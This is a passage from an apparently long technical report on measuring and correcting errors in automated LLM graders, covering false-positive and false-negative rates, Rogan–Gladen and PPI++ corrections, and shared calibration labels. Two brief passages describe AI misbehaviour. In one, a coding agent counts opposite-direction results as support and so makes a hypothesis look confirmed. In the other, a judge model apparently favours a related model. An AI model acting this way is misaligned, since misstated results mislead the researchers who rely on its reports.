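| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 19.6% | 7.8% |
| Overall | 92% | 14.8% | 6.5% |

Because α is higher than β, Narad and colleagues describe the grader as lenient and advise readers to treat HumorBench scores as upper bounds.

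The evidence of leniency is limited because the sample contained few wrong explanations. If each model supplied 100 judgements, the published rates imply about 20 wrong explanations from Gemini, 27 from GPT-4o and 10 from Claude. The grader passed about 2, 4 and 2 of these, or 8 out of 57 in total (14%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 25%). Claude's rates don't correspond exactly to whole numbers. The differences between the three models could easily be due to chance.

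A lenient grader's scores aren't necessarily upper bounds. As shown earlier, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel at a true accuracy of α / (α + β), which is about 69% here. Above that, the measured score is too low. In the validation sample, the experts passed about 243 explanations and the grader passed about 235, so the grader's score was 78% instead of 81%.

The leading models scored between about 80% and 87.5% on the full benchmark, so their scores are probably also too low. The scores on the 100 hardest elements, where the best model got about 60%, are more plausibly upper bounds.

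### An error rate with the wrong denominator

Papers sometimes report a "false positive rate" that isn't α. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested whether models would help with harmful requests in English and Hausa, and whether the tense of a request mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each of the 1,440 replies safe or unsafe. Unsafe replies are the positives, so a false positive is a safe reply that Gemini labelled unsafe. Two safety experts labelled 270 of the replies.

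The paper reports that the judge matched the human labels on 234 of 270 replies, with a precision of 94.4%, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. But both error rates appear to be shares of all 270 replies. On that basis they equal 10 and 26 replies, which add up to the 36 mismatches, and the paper also reports that the judge missed 26 unsafe replies.

The precision makes it possible to recover the real rates:

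1. If 10 flags were wrong and precision was 94.4%, the judge flagged about 177 replies, 167 of them correctly.
2. The other 67 matches were replies that both the judge and the experts called safe.
3. The experts therefore called 77 replies safe, and α is 10 / 77, or 13.0%.
4. They called 193 replies unsafe, and β is 26 / 193, or 13.5%.

The precision is rounded, so there could have been up to 170 correct flags, but this would change neither rate by more than about half a percentage point.

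Said and Sani interpret their figures to mean that the judge is rarely too strict and misses one violation in ten. The corrected rates show that it wrongly flagged about one safe reply in eight and missed about one unsafe reply in seven. They conclude that the true rate of unsafe replies is probably higher than the measured rate. This still holds for their sample, where the experts flagged 193 replies and the judge flagged 177. The judge's count is lower because most of the replies were unsafe, so almost equal values of α and β produced more missed violations than false flags.

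The reconstructed counts also give a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the human labels. Said and Sani report the same value for agreement between the two experts. They may have mislabeled the judge's kappa, in which case readers have no measure of how well the experts agreed with each other.

### Comparing the grader with two people

A grader's agreement with one person is easier to interpret if a second person has labelled the same outputs. Chauhan et al. and Ibrahim et al. both report agreement between all three raters (the grader and two people). Ibrahim et al. do so for their factual questions and for a separate set of 235 replies to harmful requests.

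| Validation | Human–human agreement | Grader and first person | Grader and second person | Grader contradicts both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues, short answers | 97.5% (κ = 0.95) | 98.8% (0.97) | 96.2% (0.93) | 5 of 390 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, factual questions | 95.7% (0.92) | 90.2% (0.81) | 86.0% (0.73) | 23 of 225 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, harmful requests | 98.3% (0.96) | 91.9% (0.82) | 91.9% (0.80) | 17 of 231 |

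The last column follows from the other three. The two people disagreed on 10 of the 235 answers to the factual questions. The judge disagreed with the first person on 23 answers and with the second on 33. With only two labels, the judge must side with one person whenever the two disagree. These counts are possible only if the judge sided with the first person on all 10 of those answers and contradicted both people on another 23.

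The judge that Ibrahim and colleagues used contradicted a label that both people gave on 10% of the factual answers, compared with 1.3% for the judge that Chauhan and colleagues used. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that their grader's errors are no larger than normal disagreement between people, and these counts support that for short answers with a reference. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe their judge as reliable and report an average kappa of 0.82 on the factual questions, but that average includes the kappa between the two people, and the average for the judge alone is 0.77.

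None of these comparisons shows whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. Anywhere from none to all of the 23 contradictions could be false positives. The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, described earlier, agreed with researchers on 88% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.74. This is close to the GPT-4o judge's agreement with the second person on factual questions, but nearly all of the *Beyond Case Law* judge's errors were correct answers that it marked wrong. A validation with two labellers needs the four outcome counts for each labeller.

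### When competent people disagree

Two careful people can disagree on a label because the rule doesn't cover a case, such as the reply "December" when the reference is "December 20". The auditor can fix this by extending the rule to cover the case and relabelling the affected outputs.

Other disagreements remain even with a clear rule. Two people may understand a rubric's definition of "insulting" the same way but differ over whether a joke fits it. Such an item is indeterminate: more than one label is reasonable. A majority vote still produces a single label, but that label may depend on who voted. If 60% of competent people would pass an output, a panel of three has a 35% chance of failing it, and a panel of 11 still has a 25% chance. A grader that always matched the majority of competent people would therefore appear to make many mistakes on such items.

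In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to split a limited labelling budget between more items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they built a simulator from five datasets of human ratings, covering toxic language, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. The simulator generated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount. The researchers then tested thousands of ways to split the budget to see which reliably detected the difference.

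One study found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. The best division depends on the measure. Many items with a few raters each work better if the score is the share of items on which a model matches the majority label, while fewer items with many raters work better if the score compares the whole distribution of opinions.

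This distinction may explain why other studies give conflicting advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable system rankings across repeated studies than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

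The number of raters needed also rises if the analysis allows for differences between people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset, when the simulations tracked each rater's behaviour across items. One likely reason is that a strict rater is strict on every item, so having the same few people label more items doesn't average out their strictness.

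An audit of a pass/fail grader is closer to the majority-label case. Two people can label each output, and several more can label the disputed ones. If the labelers still disagree, the auditor can mark the output as indeterminate and report a range for α. Suppose they agree that 100 outputs are correct and 80 are wrong, but can't agree on another 20. The grader passes 8 of the 80 wrong outputs and 15 of the 20 indeterminate ones. Without the indeterminate outputs, α is 8 / 80, or 10%. If the 15 that passed are wrong and the other 5 are correct, α is 23 / 95, or 24%. If the 15 are correct and the other 5 are wrong, α is 8 / 85, or 9%.

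Dev and colleagues used data from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Three people had labelled each reply 0 or 1, and the researchers added the labels to get a score from 0 to 3, which kept some information about disagreement. They interpret scores of 1 and 2 as partial compliance. But a score of 2 could also mean that a reply was clearly harmful and one person missed it, so the score doesn't distinguish an ambiguous reply from a labelling mistake.

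### Specialist answers

Experts are expensive, so evaluators may want to use educated non-experts to check a grader. To test how well non-experts do, RAND had three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology score all 48 BioTAQ answers, using the same criteria as the experts. GPT-4.1 also scored the answers, with the full rubric in a single prompt. Dev and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

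After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, the non-experts were off by about 14 points and GPT-4.1 was 1.5 points closer, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The pilot was too small to reliably detect a difference under about 8 points. In a similar test on school essays, three administrative assistants were off by about 16 points and GPT-4.1 was 3 points closer, a significant difference. Each research assistant took about four hours, at a cost of $240, while GPT-4.1 graded the same answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16.

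If a grader is at least as close to the experts as the labellers are, the labellers can't reliably check it, because when they disagree with the grader, they are at least as likely to be wrong. The expert criteria in BioTAQ didn't solve this problem, although they reduced each decision to whether the answer contained a specific item. Dev and colleagues recommend validating graders against domain experts before using them. They also warn that experts make mistakes, so specialist labels need a second opinion too.

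The RAND results don't provide an α for GPT-4.1, because the average distance from the expert score doesn't show whether the grader's scores were too high or too low. A grader that gives every answer 12 points too many has the same average error as one that gives half the answers 12 too many and the other half 12 too few. On a benchmark with a pass mark, the first grader would produce many more false positives.

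Labellers can also undermine a human check by using AI. If a labeller pastes an answer into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the audit compares the grader with another model. Dev and colleagues write in one place that the instructions discouraged outside resources such as web searches, and in another that labellers were neither encouraged to use the internet or AI tools nor discouraged from doing so.

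### Using a second model instead of people

The main argument for openly using a second model's labels instead of human ones is cost. The model can label every output, including those left out of a human-labelled sample. RAND's results suggest that a strong model may be at least as accurate as the non-experts an evaluator could afford, and the judge that Chauhan and colleagues tested rarely contradicted both human labellers.

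Some researchers already use models in this role. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. To test whether it made agents cite better evidence, they had three model judges decide by majority vote whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. The share of claims that passed rose from 4.6% without the system to 22.0% with it.

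The same paper also describes an error that an automated review missed but a person found by inspecting the code and outputs. One hypothesis predicted that a difference between patients and healthy people would be larger for some brain connections than for others. After a server fault, a coding agent counted any statistically significant result as support, even if it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. This made the hypothesis appear to hold in nearly every analysis. Under the corrected rule, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported it. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check for the direction of an effect, so the system may catch the same mistake if it recurs.

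The strongest argument against replacing human labelers with a second model is that it may make the same mistakes as the grader. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader passes 30 of them, an α of 15%. The second model also passes 30 of the wrong answers, including 20 that the grader passed. If an auditor treats the second model's labels as the truth, only 170 answers appear wrong. The grader passed 10 of those, so its α appears to be about 6%.

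The second model can also push the estimate up by marking correct answers wrong. If it does this to 40 answers, and the grader passes 38 of them, the apparent α rises to 48 / 210, or 23%. Without human labels, the auditor can't tell whether an estimate of 6% or 23% is too low or too high.

Adding a second judge doesn't settle which judge is right. Said and Sani had GPT-4o re-grade 150 replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's replies safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe and GPT-4o only 18%. Said and Sani attribute the gap to Gemini 2.5 Flash favouring a related model. If each of the three models under test supplied 50 replies, the gap is only four replies, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o could also have been too strict. Only human labels for those replies could show which judge was wrong.

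A second model is more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. People can label the passes it rejects and a random sample of the other passes, then weight the two groups as in the earlier example of inconsistent verdicts. Only the random sample can reveal wrong answers that both models passed. An auditor who wants the second model to label thousands of outputs without human review must first measure that model's α and β against human labels. Those rates may not hold for a new kind of text, such as the output of a steered model.

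## Correcting a benchmark score for grader error

An evaluator who has estimated α and β can work back from the measured pass rate to the true accuracy. Since p = α + Jθ, as shown earlier, solving for θ gives

θ = (p − α) / J = (p − α) / (1 − α − β).

Subtracting α removes the score a model would get if all its answers were wrong, and dividing by J undoes the narrowing of the scale. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. In their setting, p is the share of people who test positive and θ is the prevalence.

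### A worked example with 200 labels

Suppose a grader passes 310 of a model's 1,000 outputs. The evaluator draws another 200 outputs at random from the same model, and people find that 40 are correct and 160 are wrong. The grader passes 38 of the 40 and 24 of the 160, so the false negative rate β is 0.05 and the false positive rate α is 0.15. The corrected accuracy is (0.31 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05), or 20%.

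All three inputs to this calculation are estimates. Lee and colleagues combine their sampling errors in one formula:

variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + θ²β(1 − β)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs graded without human labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00051 and 0.00005. Dividing their sum by 0.64 gives about 0.0012, so the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 13% to 27%. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples, but in this example the result is the same to the nearest point.

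An interval based on the pass rate alone would run from 28% to 34%, which looks more precise but excludes the corrected estimate. In simulations with an α of 0.3, a β of 0.1 and 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was near the value where the two kinds of error cancel. Their corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

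Even grading an unlimited number of outputs would shrink the corrected interval's margin only from 6.8 points to 5.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating α on 160 wrong answers.

### Dividing the labels between right and wrong answers

The best mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set depends on the grader and on the score. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for graders that are fairly accurate:

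m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(α/β).

In the example, this gives 2.23 × 1.73, or about 3.9 wrong answers for each correct one, so out of 200 labels, 159 should go to wrong answers and 41 to correct ones. An even split would widen the margin from 6.8 points to 7.9, and the evaluator would need about 300 evenly split labels to get back to 6.8.

The rule requires α and β, which the evaluator doesn't know yet. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each type, and use the results to divide the remaining labels between the two types. This division is difficult in practice because people usually find out whether an answer is wrong only by labelling it. The difficulty matters little on a hard benchmark, where a random sample already contains mostly wrong answers. In the example, a random sample has almost exactly the recommended mix.

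On an easy benchmark with a true accuracy of 90%, the rule would require about 41 wrong answers out of 200, about twice as many as a random sample would contain. The evaluator can look for the rest among outputs that the grader marked wrong and apply the weights described earlier for audits balanced by verdict.

### When the estimate falls outside 0 to 1

Suppose the same grader passes 12% of a weaker model's outputs. The corrected accuracy is (0.12 − 0.15) / 0.80, or about −4%. The result is negative because the 15% false positive rate is itself an estimate, based on 24 passes out of 160 wrong answers. The true α could be anywhere from about 10% to 21%, and at 10% the corrected accuracy would be about 2%. Similarly, a pass rate above 95% would produce an estimate above 100%.

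Negative estimates are common when the calibration set contains few wrong answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the calibration set had only three items that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. An α estimated from three labels can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the correction subtracts a very rough estimate.

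Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. Any measured similarity rate below 3.2% therefore becomes zero after correction. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate (α) of up to about 9%, so a measured rate of 5% could also consist entirely of false positives. The study accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the error rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. It also resamples whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

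If several models have corrected scores below zero, α is probably lower on their outputs than in the calibration set. Reporting these scores only as zeros would hide this, so an evaluator should report the negative values too.

The correction can't produce an estimate above zero if the grader never gives a positive verdict. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations with AI agents that handle transactions for defects. It flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed positive rate p is 0, the corrected rate is −α/J, which is at most zero.

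### Using the human labels directly

The 200 human labels in the worked example also provide an estimate of accuracy without the grader. Forty of the 200 outputs were correct, or 20%, with a margin of 5.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise, with a margin of 6.8 points. Its formula uses the labels only to estimate how often the grader errs, and doesn't use the information they provide about the model's accuracy.

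Lee and colleagues worked out when their method is more precise than human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of graded outputs. If α and β are equal, J has to be above about 0.71. At a J of 0.80, the method is more precise only when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

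Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines both sources of information. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's pass rates on unlabelled and labelled outputs. Its refined version, PPI++, multiplies that adjustment by a number, which this section calls w:

θ = (human-labelled average) + w × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs).

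The usual symbol for w is λ, but this report uses λ for steering strength. With w = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with w = 1 it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the w that minimises the estimate's variance. In the example, this w is about 0.5. Suppose the grader had passed 34% of the unlabelled outputs but only 31% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample was then probably a little harder than the rest, and PPI++ would raise the estimate from 20% to about 21.5%.

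The table compares the methods on the original example, with 1,000 unlabelled outputs and 200 labelled ones.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rate | 31% | 2.9 |
| Human labels alone | 20% | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | 6.8 |
| PPI | 20% | 5.6 |
| PPI++ | 20% | 4.3 |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 330 human labels would be without the grader.

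### How much precision PPI++ adds

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pattern in the table is general. In large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. With pass/fail verdicts, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best w. The proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs.

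They also simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs in which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, so that J was 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

A test on real data from Chatbot Arena ranked the methods similarly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged replies from Claude Opus 4 against those of three other models, and Chen and colleagues used human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had widths of 0.76 to 0.96, which made them almost useless. The widths were 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. For some combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

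But the judges may have added nothing to the human votes in this test. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes. With that many votes and no grader, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J values were 0.14 to 0.46, too low for PPI++ to gain much from them.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) extends the approach to judges that give numerical scores. The method uses a small labelled sample to fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score and, optionally, the length of the reply. It averages the predictions over all outputs, then adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. The paper tests this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five configurations of models and instructions. With trusted labels for 5% of the outputs, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly, at about a fourteenth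 of the cost of labelling everything. Its average across all label budgets and sample sizes was 94%. The 95% intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so this experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive model's ratings, but it doesn't test agreement with people. One of the five configurations was deliberately unhelpful. It appears in four of the ten pairs, and some of those were probably easy to rank.

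### When Rogan–Gladen is more robust

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled outputs come from a different source than the ones being scored. Suppose people labelled 200 outputs from an older model that was right half the time, and the grader passed 55% of its outputs. The new model is right only 20% of the time, and the grader passes 31% of its outputs. If α and β are still 0.15 and 0.05, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. PPI subtracts the grader's five-point overestimate for the old model and gives 26%. PPI++, with the w that was best for the old model, gives about 34% because it starts from the old model's 50% accuracy.

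Lee and colleagues found the same result in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% and the accuracy in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased across that range. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

This makes Rogan–Gladen attractive for leaderboards, because a team could label one model's outputs and reuse the same α and β for every later model, provided the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change those rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for different groups, for example short and long replies, then correcting each group's score and averaging the results. This requires enough labels in every group.

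### Why a low J makes the correction unstable

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the grader is weak or when its accuracy differs between models. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so it magnifies any error in p or α. A three-point error in p becomes 3.75 points when J is 0.8 and 30 points when J is 0.1. J is itself an estimate, and an error of 0.05 in it matters much more when J is 0.1 than when J is 0.8.

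PPI++ avoids this because its best w shrinks towards zero along with J. With a nearly useless grader, the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. It is then only as precise as those labels, but the method doesn't magnify their error. Rogan–Gladen can even be worse than no correction. Fiedler cites Matthias Greiner, who showed in 2003 that a corrected prevalence estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

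### Reusing one calibration set for two models

If two models, A and B, share one calibration set, the correction subtracts the same α from both scores. It cancels when the evaluator compares them, which leaves

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J.

The shared correction divides the raw difference between the two models' scores by J. When J is positive, this doesn't change the sign of the difference, so if the grader ranks the wrong model first, the correction keeps that ranking and widens the gap.

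Suppose the labels came from model B. B's estimate is then unbiased in large samples, but A's is off by

[(1 − θ_A)(α_A − α_B) − θ_A(β_A − β_B)] / J_B.

This is Fiedler's result rewritten in terms of α and β. The estimate for A is too high if the grader passes a larger share of A's wrong answers than of B's, and too low if it fails a larger share of A's correct ones. A low J magnifies both effects. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the two models still share one set of labels. The PPI++ estimate would be unbiased only if w equaled 1/J, and Fiedler proves that it would then be identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

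Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, with a grader whose sensitivity equaled its specificity. In one set of simulations, the grader's J was 0.05 higher for the second model. Even this small difference made the 95% intervals from shared Rogan–Gladen miss the true gap too often at moderate values of J, and they missed it more often as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for the first model, and the difference in J between the models increased from zero. By the time that difference reached 0.3, shared Rogan–Gladen had a larger bias and less reliable intervals than the uncorrected scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% in both sets.

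### A corrected comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler then tested the methods on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it was accurate and led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen 2.5's answers, as if Gemma 3 were a new model with no labels.

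The table shows J for each model and judge. The last column gives J for Gemma 3 minus J for Qwen 2.5, with its 95% interval.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
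| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |

In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The next table shows each method's estimate of this gap, in points, with 95% intervals. A negative number means the method put Qwen 2.5 ahead.

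| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared labels, the correction made an already wrong estimated difference much larger, with an interval far from zero. A reader who saw only the corrected result with Mistral Large as judge would conclude that Qwen 2.5 was ahead by at least 19 points.

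The main cause was false negatives. Mistral Large failed 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. It passed most of both models' wrong answers (65% of Gemma 3's and 61% of Qwen 2.5's). With these rates, the bias formula gives an error of about −46 points for Gemma 3, which explains most of the gap between its true accuracy of 77% and its corrected score of 24%.

Gemma 4 31B also failed 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers. The matching rates suggest that the answers themselves were partly the cause. For example, Gemma 3 may often have given too little reasoning to justify the right letter. Such an answer is correct according to the answer key but fails under the judges' instructions. Some of the low J values may therefore reflect a mismatch between the judging rule and the trusted labels. This wouldn't make the correction any safer, since an evaluator could easily create the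 same mismatch without noticing.

Correcting each model with its own labels removed the false confidence, but left intervals about 100 points wide. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also found that correcting the models separately left an interval that included zero. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead. One likely reason is that PPI++ stays close to the labelled average when J is low, and the third of the questions used for calibration may have favoured Gemma 3 by chance. Doubling the labels narrowed the PPI++ intervals, but neither then contained the true lead.

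Shared labels also failed in mathematics, where the warning signs were much weaker because the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Gemma 3 led Qwen 2.5 by only 0.3 points, yet shared Rogan–Gladen put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a gap of less than one point with each judge.

A raw comparison can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large as judge gave Gemma 3 a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. But it scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The errors cancelled because they were about the same size, and an evaluator couldn't count on that with another pair of models.

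Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model they compare and the difference in J, with intervals for both. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to share labels, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. In mathematics, about 430 labelled answers per model still left a margin of about 0.13 on the difference for Mistral Large. A team with that many labels for each model doesn't need to share them, because it can use PPI++.

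### When to correct, report a range or replace the grader

Correction is safest when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being scored. In that case, PPI++ is the better choice, with separate labels for each model. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labelled outputs have a different true accuracy from the scored ones and there is good evidence that α and β have stayed the same. Landesberg and Narayan check a reused calibration by labelling a small sample from each new configuration and testing whether the average prediction error is zero. Their calibration passed this test for three configurations but overrated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. When a configuration fails the test, they either recalibrate or don't report a score for it.

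An evaluator who wants to know only whether a model meets a fixed standard doesn't need to estimate its accuracy. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead converts the standard to the grader's scale. Suppose at most 20% of outputs may contain a certain fault, and the grader that checks for it has an α of 0.15 and a β of 0.05. The limit for flagged outputs is then 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 31%. This method avoids dividing by J and can't produce a negative rate, but the test still has to allow for uncertainty in α and β.

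When the error rates are known only roughly, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected score. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how bounds on a grader's sensitivity and specificity imply bounds on the true rate. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator is confident only that α is between 0.10 and 0.20 and β between 0.02 and 0.10. The lowest accuracy compatible with a pass rate of 31% is (0.31 − 0.20) / 0.78, or 14%, and the highest is (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 26%, before allowing for sampling error in p. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a range whenever the calibration data don't cover the outputs being scored or the judge is barely informative. It also recommends reporting a range of possible ranks for each model instead of a single ranking.

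A grader with a very low J isn't worth correcting. If α and β are equal, half of the outputs are correct and the number of graded outputs is unlimited, PPI++ makes each human label as informative as 1 / (1 − J²) labels used without the grader. So 100 labels are equivalent to about 280 with a J of 0.8, 133 with a J of 0.5 and only 104 with a J of 0.2. When J is that low, the evaluator can drop the grader and report the human-labelled average, or improve the grader, for example by giving it a reference answer, and then measure α and β again.

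## When grader error differs between two conditions

Most evaluations compare two conditions, such as two models or two prompts. If the grader inflated both scores by the same amount, subtracting one from the other would remove the error. The reported difference is wrong when the grader inflates one score more than the other.

The signed error in a condition is the measured pass rate minus the true accuracy. Since p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ),

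p − θ = α(1 − θ) − βθ.

The first term is the share of all outputs that are false positives, and the second is the share that are false negatives. For conditions A and B, it follows that

p_B − p_A = (θ_B − θ_A) + (signed error in B − signed error in A).

Suppose a new prompt leaves a model's true accuracy at 0.40 but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so the grader's false-positive rate α rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The false-negative rate β stays at 0.05.

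| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| False positives, as a share of all outputs | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 |
| False negatives, as a share of all outputs | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 |
| Signed error | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Measured pass rate | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The grader's scores show a six-point gain that doesn't exist. With 1,000 outputs per condition, an ordinary significance test gives this gain a p-value of about 0.007, and a larger sample would make it look even more certain. An audit that pooled the two conditions would probably not raise concerns, because the grader judges 92% of all outputs correctly.

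### Equal and unequal error rates

Even if α and β are the same in both conditions, the more accurate condition has fewer false positives and more false negatives, so its signed error is lower. This difference is (α + β) times the true gain, which shrinks the measured gain to J times the true gain, as described earlier.

When the error rates differ as well, the reported difference is

p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + (α_B − α_A)(1 − θ_B) − (β_B − β_A)θ_B.

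The first term is the true difference multiplied by the grader's J in condition A, which shrinks it. The other two terms come from the unequal error rates and can enlarge, hide or reverse the difference. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A product change raises true accuracy by two points to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's outputs. The true gain adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points to measured accuracy and the lower sensitivity subtracts 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 points, so measured accuracy falls by 0.25 points.

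In the formula, the true accuracy in condition B determines whether a gap in α or in β matters more. On a hard benchmark, where that accuracy is 20%, a ten-point gap in α changes the difference by eight points, while the same gap in β changes it by two. On an easy benchmark, where it is 80%, the effects are reversed.

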